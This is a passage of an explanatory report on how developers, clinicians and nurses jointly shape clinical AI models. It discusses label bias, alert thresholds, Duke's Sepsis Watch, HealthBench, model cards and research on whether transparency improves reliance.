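Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a different prediction target. They measured bias as the number of extra chronic conditions Black patients had compared with White patients at the same score. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this bias by 84%. Their original analysis covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the figures may not apply to other products, but any model that predicts spending instead of illness could have the same flaw.

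Illness may not be the ideal target either. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that these care programmes have limited places, so the score should identify the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Those aren't always the sickest patients. A care coordinator may do more for someone with badly managed diabetes than for someone whose disease no longer responds to treatment. A physician is more likely than a developer to know which patients would benefit more.

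Developers have tools for comparing targets, but someone has to think of the candidates first. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested one such tool on the cost example, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, to choose between total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions.

### Data, labels and the measure of success

Suksakul and colleagues studied a customer-support chatbot through the diaries of two engineers who helped build it at a software company. The first version drew its answers from the company's manuals, and the answers often differed from how support staff solved customers' problems. The engineers redesigned the chatbot around structured troubleshooting knowledge written by people. They also gave support staff a web page for updating topics and recording questions that the chatbot couldn't resolve. Because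 the diaries are the engineers' own account, they are better evidence of why the design changed than of how much the change helped.

Developers who ask experts for examples of good work also have to decide which experts to ask. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Tom Kochan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described call-centre training that used only older white men as examples of best practice. Workers had to copy these men even if they had other good ways of handling a call. A model that learned from the same examples would probably rate those other ways as mistakes.

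Groups can also differ in what they count as success. Developers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined the second version of a model that the software company Epic supplies to hundreds of American hospitals. Across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, the area ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but the study also found a low positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) and a high alert burden.

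A model can have a large area under the ROC curve and a low positive predictive value when the condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ward patients deteriorate, and the model flags 16 of them but also raises false alarms for 98 of the other 980. A developer can accurately report that the model catches 80% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and a nurse can also accurately report that about six out of seven alerts are false.

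### Setting the alert threshold

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how bad they are compared with missed patients. Let *p* be a patient's risk of deteriorating, C_FN the cost of missing a patient who deteriorates (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). These costs can include harm as well as money. Without an alert, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. With an alert, it is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The hospital should alert when the first is larger than the second, which means when

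*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Domain experts can best estimate how bad each kind of error is. If intensive-care physicians judge a missed case to be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, which is 10 on the hospital's scale from 0 to 100. The hospital's original threshold of 60 would make sense only if a false alarm were one and a half times as bad as a missed case, which few people on the ward would accept.

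Physicians may find it hard to say how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm, but they can use the formula to see how much their uncertainty matters. If one physician says five times and another says twenty, the thresholds are about 0.17 and 0.05. The developers can then count how many more patients the lower threshold would flag, and the physicians can decide whether their disagreement is worth settling. Patients may weigh the two errors differently from physicians, since they bear most of the harm from a missed case and do little of the work that a false alarm creates.

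The formula works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated risks match observed frequencies. Of every 100 patients with a score of 10, about 10 should go on to need intensive care. Developers can check this by grouping past patients by score and counting how many in each group needed it. If only 5 in 100 patients with a score of 10 did, the model overstates the risk at that score, and the developers need to rescale the scores or raise the threshold to the score at which 10 in 100 needed intensive care.

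End-users know how many alerts they can handle. Suppose a threshold of 10 flags 200 patients a day, but the nurses can properly assess only 60. If the hospital changes nothing, the nurses will have to choose which 60 to see or give all 200 a quick glance.

The hospital could raise the threshold until the model flags only 60 patients a day. If that happens at a score of 30, the hospital is treating a missed patient as only about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If 15% of the 140 patients the model no longer flags deteriorate, 21 patients a day will do so without an alert. The hospital could instead pay for the 140 extra checks, which at 20 minutes each would take about 47 nursing hours a day. It could also shorten the first check, for example by having one nurse review charts and send colleagues only to the patients who seem to need a visit.

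The calculation treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but once the nurses have no spare time, another false alarm can delay a visit to someone who is really ill. The physicians therefore need to know how busy the nurses are before deciding how much weight to give false alarms.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke Health, an academic health system in North Carolina, faced most of these choices while building a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe the project in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Clinicians proposed it in October 2015. Patients often received some of the recommended treatments, but staff didn't always complete the follow-up steps due three and six hours later. Earlier automated alarms had tired staff without improving outcomes. According to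 HIMSS, a health-technology organisation, only 6.8% of the patients Duke's previous program flagged had sepsis.

The team included data scientists, statisticians, IT leaders, emergency, intensive-care and inpatient physicians, and rapid response nurses, who attend to deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. Clinicians decided which measurements, thresholds and time windows would define sepsis. In past admissions, 68% of sepsis cases arose within 24 hours of arrival at the emergency department, so the team started there.

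Clinical leaders on the design team for a sepsis warning model cared most about positive predictive value and were willing to give up interpretability for better performance. They reasoned that sepsis has many causes and that treatment is largely the same for all of them. Some of the emergency physicians who later received the warnings wanted to know how the model reached its predictions. Domain experts on a design team and end-users in the same profession can therefore want different things.

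The clinicians also decided to send the alerts to the rapid response nurses, because emergency staff were already tired of alarms. The team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour and set the threshold with that limit in mind. Before launch, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and about 7 were at high risk.

This created a new job, which the nurses called "Sepsis Watch nurse". The nurse on duty monitors every emergency patient on a tablet, reads the charts of those the model flags and phones the emergency physician. A patient goes on the treatment list only after the physician has reviewed the case and confirmed it. The nurse then checks that the treatments happen on time.

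Designers met the nurses repeatedly to work on the application, which began as a display of model outputs and became a tool for managing the whole process. An early version could hide a patient for 12 hours, but the next version kept every patient visible. After the launch in November 2018, the team responded to feedback by having nurses call the bedside nurse directly about unfinished treatments. They had been phoning the charge nurse at intake, who was supposed to pass messages on. The team also raised the comment limit from 80 to 200 characters and marked treatments that a physician had ordered but nobody had given.

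In early 2019, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed 7 emergency physicians and 8 rapid response nurses about Sepsis Watch for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. The nurses liked the application and thought its model was accurate. The physicians trusted the model less and found the nurses' calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new from them. In response, the team stopped requiring a call if the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. Four of the 15 interviewees had helped develop Sepsis Watch, which may have made the answers more favourable.

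One physician complained that ordering blood cultures almost guaranteed a call an hour later. The model's design probably explains this. Its inputs included clinicians' actions, such as giving antibiotics. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, which tested the model, also counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a blood culture. The model was therefore partly predicting whether physicians would suspect sepsis. The developers included clinicians' actions because they improved the model's performance on the developers' measure, but this may have made some alerts less useful to the physicians.

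The nurses also sometimes caused delays by waiting for more information to appear in the record before calling about a high-risk patient, which used up part of the time an early warning was supposed to save.

Sendak and colleagues estimate that the project also took about 8,000 hours of staff time, excluding the students and trainees who worked on it. A hospital without its own data scientists might find it hard to repeat. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model's predictions in another health system's emergency departments, but a new hospital would also need people to do the nurses' part of the work.

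### Did Sepsis Watch help patients?

Sendak and colleagues don't report any effect on patients. They give figures only from before the launch, when 51% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, has since claimed that Duke doubled its three-hour compliance with SEP-1, Medicare's set of recommended sepsis treatments, but doesn't explain how. The claim can't refer to the 51%, because doubling that would exceed 100%. The Medicare figures presumably cover different patients or require more steps.

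HIMSS credits Sepsis Watch with a 31% reduction in sepsis deaths, again without describing a method. HIMSS was also promoting its own certification programme, which it says guided the project. The team had planned a study comparing patients before and after the launch, and BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists it as completed in July 2019 with 32,003 participants. Such a comparison can't fully separate the system's effect from that of other changes at the hospital.

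Choosing compliance as the main outcome adds another difficulty, because compliance is easy to record, as cost was in the Obermeyer case, but may be a poor guide to what matters for patients. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* followed 590 patients with sepsis and found that those who received compliant care seemed less likely to die. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how ill the patients were and how hard their sepsis was to recognise. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, Ford's 2025 review, *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, found a significant survival benefit in only 5 of the 12 studies that looked for one, and none of the studies was a randomized trial.

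Better evidence exists for a different sepsis model. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared patients before and after the model's introduction in two emergency departments. Compliance rose by 5.0 percentage points and in-hospital deaths related to sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Nurses reported telling the physician about the warning in about 55% of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. This suggests that the model's benefit depends a good deal on the person who passes on the warning.

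The Duke case shows in detail how clinicians and nurses changed Sepsis Watch, but not how much their involvement improved care, because no study has compared the system with a version that developers designed alone.

### How the groups misunderstand each other

In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations and found that teams mainly had trouble setting requirements, obtaining training data, and fitting the model into the rest of the product. Customers and managers often expected more accuracy than a model could deliver. Data scientists received vague goals, or data that they had no one to ask about. The interviews predate the current generation of language models, but later studies report similar problems.

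*Trust and Transparency in AI* reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Ten described isolated departments and gaps in communication, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. The participants worked in areas such as cybersecurity, data analysis, marketing and customer support. None was a machine-learning engineer, so the study is more informative about the departments around a development team than about the team itself.

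Some misunderstandings arise because people use the same words for different things. At Duke, emergency physicians sometimes saw that a patient had stable vital signs and concluded that a high-risk alert was wrong. The model was predicting what might happen in the next few hours, so a patient who still looked well could be the kind it was meant to find. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that people misunderstood this point most often. A physician who treats a prediction as a diagnosis may reject a useful warning and later remember it as a false alarm.

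People can also misjudge what their colleagues know. Physicians asked the nurses why the model had rated a patient as high-risk, but the application showed only the rating. Having to explain the system was awkward for the nurses, who hadn't built it and barely knew the physicians. Some physicians also worried about being sued if they ignored a warning and the patient later developed sepsis.

Developers and experts can disagree about quality even when they understand each other. In Suksakul and colleagues' study, automated metrics sometimes conflicted with expert judgement. Having experts check everything took too long, so teams used expert review selectively, particularly when the metrics didn't match what people saw in practice. This approach won't reveal a problem that the metrics don't detect and the people using the system haven't noticed.

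### Mock outputs, silent trials and shared error review

Teams can reduce these misunderstandings by giving everyone something concrete to look at. Before the model exists, developers can show end-users mock outputs, invented examples of what it might produce. A nurse who sees a score of 72 for an imaginary patient at three in the morning can say what they would do next, whom they would call and what else they would need to know. If they would do nothing differently, the hospital learns this before paying for a model. At Duke, the designers went through several versions of the interface with the nurses, who later practised on a test version filled with artificial patient data.

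A silent trial comes later, when the model runs on live data but the staff treating patients don't see its outputs. Duke ran one for three months, which let the team correct problems with data formats and test the whole system from the hospital's records to the nurse's screen. A silent trial is also the last chance to measure the model's errors before anyone reacts to its alerts. After launch, a nurse may respond to an alert and prevent the predicted deterioration, which makes a correct alert look false. But a silent trial can't show whether staff will trust the alerts or have time for them.

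It can also raise an ethical problem, because the people running the trial may see that a patient is in danger. Duke told the clinical leaders who had access to the outputs to contact the treating team if a patient needed immediate action.

In a shared error review, developers, domain experts and end-users examine each false alarm and each patient the model missed. They try to work out whether the data arrived late, the label was wrong, the model lacked some information or the case was unpredictable. For example, a nurse may recognise that a loose sensor caused a pulse reading that a developer might see only as unusual.

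A review should include patients who deteriorated without an alert as well as those who had one. During the silent trial, clinical leaders at Duke reviewed 50 high-risk cases after 72 hours, when it was clearer what had happened to the patients. This helped them judge whether the threshold was right, but a review of high-risk cases can't find patients the model failed to flag. One emergency physician later told Sandhu and colleagues about at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.

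Individual cases can also help communicate results. Sendak and colleagues found that hospital leaders and managers wanted numbers and trends, while frontline clinicians cared more about particular patients. The team planned to send physicians and nurses reports on the patients they had treated. Several physicians had asked for similar information, including the cases of sepsis they had missed and the model had detected.

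Duke was less open in how it described Sepsis Watch. The team called it a tool to support staff and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its communications. This may have made physicians more willing to try it, but it can't have helped them understand that its predictions came from a machine-learning model.

### Physicians as examiners in HealthBench

A company that builds a general-purpose language model can't consult every hospital that might use it, but it can ask domain experts to define a good answer. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries to do this for *HealthBench* (2025), a test of how well language models respond to health questions. The test contains 5,000 conversations, some generated by models and others written by people trying to expose weaknesses. The users in these conversations include patients and health professionals.

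For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of things that a good response should include or avoid. Each item is worth between −10 and +10 points, depending on its importance and whether it describes something good or bad. The rubrics contain 48,562 different items. Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks which items the response meets. The score is the total points for those items divided by the highest possible total, which counts only the positive items.

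Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain. Under the rubric, a response might earn 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for using plain language, and lose 8 for suggesting that they wait until morning. A response that recommends an ambulance in plain language but also says that waiting is probably fine would get 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 points out of 20, or 30%. The physicians use their judgement both to choose the items and to set the points for each.

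OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions on whether a response meets an item with those of physicians, using 34 especially important HealthBench items that had gone through a process of physician consensus. It measured agreement with macro F1, which gives equal weight to the items a response meets and those it doesn't, and on which 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71. In five of HealthBench's seven areas, it agreed with the physicians more closely than the average physician did. This supports using the model as a grader, but it also means that physicians often disagreed with each other. Most HealthBench items apply to only one conversation and didn't go through the same consensus process.

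A rubric can't reward something its writers didn't think of. It may favour long responses that cover many items over a short one that a frightened patient would read. Because HealthBench grades a single response, it doesn't show whether the patient understood the advice, called the ambulance or recovered. A hospital that wanted to use a high-scoring model would still have to decide which patients to use it for, who should check its answers and how many they could check in a day.

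## How joint work makes a model more transparent

Developers, domain experts and end-users can make a model more transparent to its later users by passing on what they learn from each other. But people may also have questions about a model that nobody in the group can answer.

### What participation can and cannot reveal

People use the word "transparency" for at least four kinds of information. Participation affects some of them much more than others:

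| Transparency of | Example from the hospital's risk score | What participation can change |
|---|---|---|
| The development process | Why the team chose transfer to intensive care as the sign of deterioration | A lot, because participants can ask for reasons and write them down |
| The data | Which patients the records cover and when staff entered the readings | A lot for the hospital's own data, but little for data that a vendor keeps to itself |
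| The model's workings | How a neural network turns one patient's readings into a score of 72 | Very little once the model exists |
| Its use in a given decision | Whether the nurse saw the score and what the nurse did about it | A lot, because the hospital sets its own rules for this |

A neural network calculates a score by passing the readings through layers of adjustable numbers called weights. It may have thousands or millions of weights, and usually no single weight represents anything a physician would recognise, such as blood loss. A committee would not make the network easier to interpret just by discussing it.

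The committee has more influence before the model is built. It can ask for a model that people can follow by hand, such as a score that adds two points for a fast pulse and three for low blood pressure, and accept any loss of accuracy. At Duke, the clinical leaders chose performance instead. A committee can also ask the developers to add a method that estimates which readings contributed most to each score. These methods only approximate what the network did, and they may or may not help people judge a score.

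Even a patient who fully understood the network wouldn't know whether the score had affected their care. The hospital can provide that information by telling patients about the score and recording when staff saw it and what they did next. Nurses and patients are well placed to say which of these records would be worth the extra work.

### How questions and cases bring information out

Joint work can make a model more transparent because experts and users tell developers what they need to know. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians in the Netherlands and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. The clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developers had left out, so that they could compare the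 patient in front of them with the patients in the data. One gave pregnant patients and people with a body mass index over 30 as examples of exclusions that a busy clinician could easily forget.

Knowing what a model was designed for can prevent serious mistakes. Mingels and colleagues mention INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning after a patient has completed curative treatment. When people used it to guide the choice of primary treatment, which it wasn't designed for, the recommendations were inadequate.

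The clinicians also found the area under the ROC curve hard to use. One pointed out that a model could score 0.88 and still have the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for a particular question. Another could work out what such measures meant but couldn't tell whether a given value was good. A developer who hears this can report missed cases and false alarms at the threshold the hospital will use.

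Questions from outside the development team can also make developers write down assumptions they hadn't noticed. *Reality Check*, a position paper by Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), argues that this is one benefit of involving stakeholders but doesn't measure it. For example, some surgical risk tools ask for the ASA score, an anaesthetist's rating of how ill a patient is before an operation. In *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, a clinician from another specialty described having to look up the scale and wonder whether a patient was "really a two or a three". The developers of such a tool have assumed that everyone will enter the same number for the same patient. Once someone questions this, the developers can add a definition and test how much the result changes between a two and a three.

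Finally, experts know about kinds of cases that an average can hide. Suppose 100 patients in the risk score's test data deteriorated, and the model flagged 80 in time. Five of the 100 were taking heart drugs that keep the pulse steady, and the model flagged only one of these five. Without these five patients, the detection rate would be 79 out of 95, or 83%, so the problem is almost invisible in the overall rate of 80%. A physician who knows how the drugs work can tell the developers to check these patients separately. Five patients are too few for a reliable rate, but enough to justify a warning and a search for more cases.

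Developers can correct the experts' assumptions in turn. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the same Dutch interviews, describes a clinician who would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how a fitter patient might respond to treatment. The clinician was right that calendar age is a poor measure of fitness. But the model was trained on patients' real ages, so entering a false one could make its prediction worse, and a developer would be more likely to notice this problem.

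### Six workshops in Geneva

Bjelogrlic and colleagues designed a full process for finding out what people need to know about clinical AI and tried it at Geneva University Hospitals. They thought existing requirements relied too much on regulators and technical experts and too little on the people who would act on a system's outputs.

The panel had 31 members, chosen from 44 applicants. Besides health professionals, developers, patient partners and students, it included four administrative staff, two communication staff, a researcher, a parent and an informal carer. Between 20 and 29 people attended each one-hour workshop, where they usually worked in small groups with mixed backgrounds. All 29 people who answered the opening questionnaire had used AI, but 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency.

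Each workshop built on the previous ones. An "indicator" here is something specific that a hospital could disclose or provide, such as the model's confidence in an answer.

| Workshop | Input | What participants did | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploration | Seven open questions, with no technical introduction | Wrote their ideas on sticky notes and discussed them | 275 statements, which three researchers sorted into 74 categories and 10 themes |
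| 2. Priorities | 26 candidate indicators | Sorted each one as essential, useful or accessory | 18 indicators in order of priority |
| 3. Thresholds | The 18 indicators and five clinical scenarios | Rated the risk and the minimum transparency they would accept | Requirements for each scenario |
| 4. Technical briefing | The same questionnaire, after a briefing of up to 20 minutes | Rated the scenarios again | Any changes in the requirements |
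| 5. Legal round table | Legal questions from workshops 3 and 4 | Discussed them with lawyers | Legal limits and wording for the proposals |
| 6. Solutions | Practical proposals for the indicators | Voted on each proposal and suggested changes | Ratings of 151 proposals and a final list of 20 indicators |

The process was only partly bottom-up, since the researchers took the 26 candidate indicators from three expert documents: a Swiss e-government standard, the EU AI Act and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Participants kept returning to two topics that the first 18 indicators didn't cover, data confidentiality and patient consent. The researchers added both for the final workshop, bringing the total to 20. These additions are the clearest sign that the panel contributed something the expert lists would have lacked.

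In the second workshop, 84% of participants (between 17 and 24 people, given the attendance) rated the ability to request human review of an automated decision as essential, and nobody rated it as accessory. 68% gave the "essential" rating to explaining the factors behind a decision, to documenting the training data and to stating the model's confidence, and 4% gave it to the environmental impact of AI.

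The panel's most popular transparency indicator was human review, which is more a safeguard than a kind of information, so participants were in effect asking for human oversight. Its ranking also depended on the question. When participants rated the minimum transparency they would accept, on a scale from 1 to 10, the model's confidence scored higher, averaging 8.7 across the scenarios compared with 8.2 for human review.

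The five scenarios gave AI more and more influence over a patient's care. These are the average requirements after the technical briefing:

| Scenario | Minimum transparency (1–10) |
|---|---|
| A public chatbot informs patients about symptoms and care | 6.54 |
| An internal tool summarises documents for a clinician | 7.18 |
| AI helps decide which patients to see first | 7.44 |
| AI proposes a diagnosis | 7.68 |
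| AI recommends a treatment | 7.71 |

Bjelogrlic and colleagues conclude that people want more transparency as AI intervenes more deeply. The averages rise, but more than half of the increase comes between the first two scenarios, and the averages for diagnosis and treatment are practically equal. Participants also disagreed widely, with standard deviations of about 2 to 4 points for most indicators. Some indicators didn't follow the pattern, such as the requirement for human review, which was highest for deciding whom to see first, at 9.0, and fell to 8.2 for treatment.

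After the briefing on what explanation methods can and cannot do, the average requirement in each scenario rose by at most 0.25 points, far too little to count as a real change given how much the answers varied. The briefing didn't relieve participants' concerns either. The researchers see this as a reason not to substitute training for building transparency into a system, though they acknowledge that a longer or different briefing might have had more effect.

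In the last workshop, eight subgroups voted on the proposals. They accepted 79 of the 151 as they stood, marked 44 for discussion and 26 for rework, and rejected 2. The 44 also had high average ratings, but the subgroups disagreed about them. One rejected proposal was to record the AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan. Such a record would show how staff had used a model in a given decision. Participants also doubted that a right to speak to a person was feasible in the highest-stakes scenarios. The research team had written nearly all of the proposals, and participants only four.

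The study covers one hospital, and its volunteers were probably more curious about AI than their colleagues. It recorded what people said they would require and didn't measure how they relied on a model, so it can't show that meeting these requirements would improve decisions. Bjelogrlic and colleagues offer the method as their main result and advise against generalising from the numbers. They plan to add the accepted solutions to tools already in use at the hospital and then measure reliance.

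### Model cards and datasheets

Workshops end and staff leave, so a group that wants to inform later users has to write things down. The usual form is a model card, a document of a page or two that describes a model and how to use it. *AID-RT*, which proposes a version for radiotherapy, traces the first template to Mitchell and colleagues at Google in 2018. In the same year, Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a similar document for a dataset. It records what the data contains, why and how someone collected it, and how they cleaned it.

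According to *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, the original model card has nine sections. Developers can complete some of them alone, but need help with others:

| Section | What it records | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Name, version, type and maker | Developers |
| Intended use | Purpose, users and unsuitable uses | Domain experts and end-users, with developers |
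| Factors | Groups or conditions for which results may differ | Domain experts, and affected persons who know where care differs |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and the threshold | Domain experts choose them and developers calculate them |
| Evaluation data | The cases used for testing | Developers, with staff who recorded the data |
| Training data | The cases the model learned from | Developers, with staff who recorded the data |
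| Quantitative analyses | Results overall and for each group | Developers |
| Ethical considerations | Possible harms and who would bear them | Affected persons and domain experts, with developers |
| Caveats and recommendations | Known limits and what to do about them | All groups |

The developers whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed agreed that they needed help describing a model's biases and limitations, which they found hard with only a technical background. One said that a developer without much clinical knowledge would struggle to judge which problems were critical enough to report. They recommended writing these descriptions in interdisciplinary groups and looking for possible misuse while clinicians try out a prototype.

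Newer templates add fields for particular kinds of work. *SMART*, a template for clinical models, has fields for the limits of intended use, the patients in the data, benefits and risks, safe use and plans for monitoring. Its example card is for a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic lung disease over the next 12 months. The card restricts the model to hospital outpatients aged 40 or older with a confirmed diagnosis.

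### How complete the documents are

Most of the evidence on how complete model documentation is comes from Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 model cards there. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. About 60% covered unsuitable uses, and a similar share covered bias and fairness, often superficially. Information about usage appeared under 97 different headings, which could make it hard to find.

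*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes the information that software extracted about 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The software found training or reference datasets for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. Nearly every model had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

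Some of these gaps may be errors by the software, which implausibly found no statement of intended use for any model. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), researchers who read 18 cards for popular models found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. Those cards were much longer than usual, even for popular models, so they probably give too favourable a picture. The true figures for a typical model are likely to lie between those of the two studies.

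The sections that developers tend to leave out or treat superficially often require other people's knowledge. This may be because developers mostly write the cards alone, but secrecy or lack of time could also explain the pattern. None of these studies covers the documents that vendors give to hospitals privately.

A vendor can document a poor model thoroughly, so a complete model card doesn't mean the model is good. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only a weak positive correlation between how comprehensive a card was and how well the model performed.

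### Two cards for the same risk score

The hospital's developers might write a card like the one in the middle column below. The right-hand column shows what they might write after working on it with intensive-care physicians and ward nurses. All the details are invented.

| Section | Developers alone | With experts and users |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Predicts deterioration in adult inpatients | Helps ward nurses decide whom to check first. Do not use it to allocate intensive-care beds or to skip a patient who looks ill |
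| Predicted outcome | Deterioration within 24 hours | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Patients who needed a bed but didn't get one count as stable, so the score may be too low for similar patients |
| Data | 80,000 hospital stays, with missing values filled in automatically | The same stays. On busy mornings, nurses may enter readings two hours after taking them |
| Performance | Area under the ROC curve of 0.88 | At a threshold of 30, about 24 of the 60 daily alerts are correct. At least 21 other patients a day deteriorate without an alert |
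| Groups | Results by age and sex | The same results, with a warning that the score may stay low in bleeding patients who take certain heart drugs |
| Known limits | Performance may vary between settings | The seven o'clock score often uses readings from the night before. Take a fresh pulse before relying on a low score |

A nurse can act on the advice about the seven o'clock score, but not on "performance may vary between settings". The developers' version is accurate but incomplete, though it might be enough for an engineer.

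The longer card describes where a score comes from, when it tends to be wrong and what to do then. It still doesn't explain how the network calculates the score, but a nurse with twelve patients may find the card more useful than an account of the network's weights.

### Time and trade secrets

Joint work takes time from people who have little to spare. In Geneva, the participants spent a total of 120 to 174 hours in the six workshops, not counting the researchers' preparation and analysis. Even a single interview can take more time than people have. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians, and 8 of the 18 who didn't take part said they had no time.

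Software can do some of the writing. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) explores using a language model to write the cards. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to check and score the public documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Both approaches depend on what people have already written. If no nurse has told anyone about the late readings, a language model can't add them to the card, and a completeness check won't reveal that they are missing. A hospital could leave the routine sections to software and use its meetings to discuss intended use, groups and known limits.

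Secrecy is harder to deal with because, as Mamirov and colleagues point out, detailed documentation can reveal a vendor's training methods, data sources and design choices to competitors. Buyers then have to take a lot on trust. Ten of the 15 professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* said they had to rely on blind faith that other companies complied with the rules.

But a hospital can learn much of what it needs to know without seeing trade secrets. The vendor can name the patients it excluded without publishing its code, and a silent trial can show how often the score misses patients on the hospital's own wards. For more sensitive details, an outside auditor could examine the model in confidence and report the results, although the hospital would then have to trust the auditor. The Geneva panel accepted stronger external audits as one of its solutions.

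### Documents that nobody reads

A model card can satisfy a committee or an auditor even if clinicians never read it. Mingels and colleagues showed their interviewees three documents about the same model: a model card, a checklist for academic publications called TRIPOD-AI, and Model Facts, a format based on the boxes that summarise a medicine's benefits and risks. The interviewees liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most. All 16 saw the documents in the same order, which may have influenced their preferences. Many of the clinicians said that they or their colleagues wouldn't have time to read about a model, and they expected people to ignore or forget disclaimers.

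*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, notes that model cards are not yet widely used and that clinicians lack the time, training and information from manufacturers to check AI tools themselves. In the United States, the federal health-technology office has proposed dropping its requirement for model cards in certified software. According to the law firm Reed Smith, one reason the office gave was that the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful.

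Longer documents could make the problem worse. One developer in the Dutch interviews thought clinicians should know all of a model's shortcomings but didn't want to overwhelm them with information they couldn't use. In their second analysis, Mingels and colleagues conclude that no single package of information suits every clinician, because some interviewees wanted more detail and others found the existing material too technical. They also question their first study's assumption that more and better information would lead to safe use.

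The interviewees suggested putting the information in layers. The software would show the essentials beside the output, and anyone who wanted more could open a summary or the full validation study. In the hospital, the nurse's screen might show only the score and the time of each reading behind it, such as "pulse taken at 22:40". The nurse could click once to open a page on the model's known limits, and the governance committee would keep the full model card and the datasheet.

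Someone then has to choose what goes in the top layer. If the developers choose alone, they may show the area under the ROC curve and leave the late readings two clicks away, where few nurses will look. Watching nurses use a draft screen on a busy morning would be a good way to learn which facts they need at a glance.

Patients need their own explanation of a model, and *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* treats transparency towards them as a separate task from transparency towards clinicians. A patient on the ward has little use for a detection rate, but may want to know that a nurse checks the score and whom to ask for a review. The Geneva panel gave some support to this tailoring, as 60% of its members rated adapting explanations to the audience as essential.

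## Whether transparency and user control improve reliance

The third step of the argument is that better information about a model, whether from a good model card or a well-chosen line on a nurse's screen, helps people follow the model when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same kind of advice with different explanations. They have also tested the effects of giving people a say in how a model is built or letting them change its output.

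### Why an explanation could help or mislead

Suppose a patient's risk score is 72, and the screen shows that a breathing rate of 34 contributed most. The nurse counts 16 breaths in a minute and realises that someone typed the wrong number. Without the explanation, the nurse would have had to go through every reading. Such an explanation can reduce over-reliance by making errors quicker to spot. If explanations cut a three-minute check to 30 seconds, a reviewer who used to catch one error per hour of checking would catch six.

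This works only if the explanation contains something the nurse can check and the check exposes the error. If the breathing rate really is 34 because the patient has just climbed the stairs, the explanation is accurate but the score is still too high.

An explanation can also increase over-reliance if people treat it as a sign of competence. A colleague who gives reasons has usually thought about the case, so people may not examine a model's reasons before trusting it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted an AI system more, and felt surer of their own diagnoses, when it explained its classifications with text and marked regions of the image. The extra trust helps or does harm depending on whether the AI is right.

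### Earlier experiments on explanations

By 2023, researchers had evidence that explanations often fail to improve reliance. Bjelogrlic and colleagues summarise three of the main studies. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that adding explanations did not automatically make people and AI perform better together than either did alone. In a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), predictions from a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations didn't prevent this. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer take less effort than accepting it blindly.

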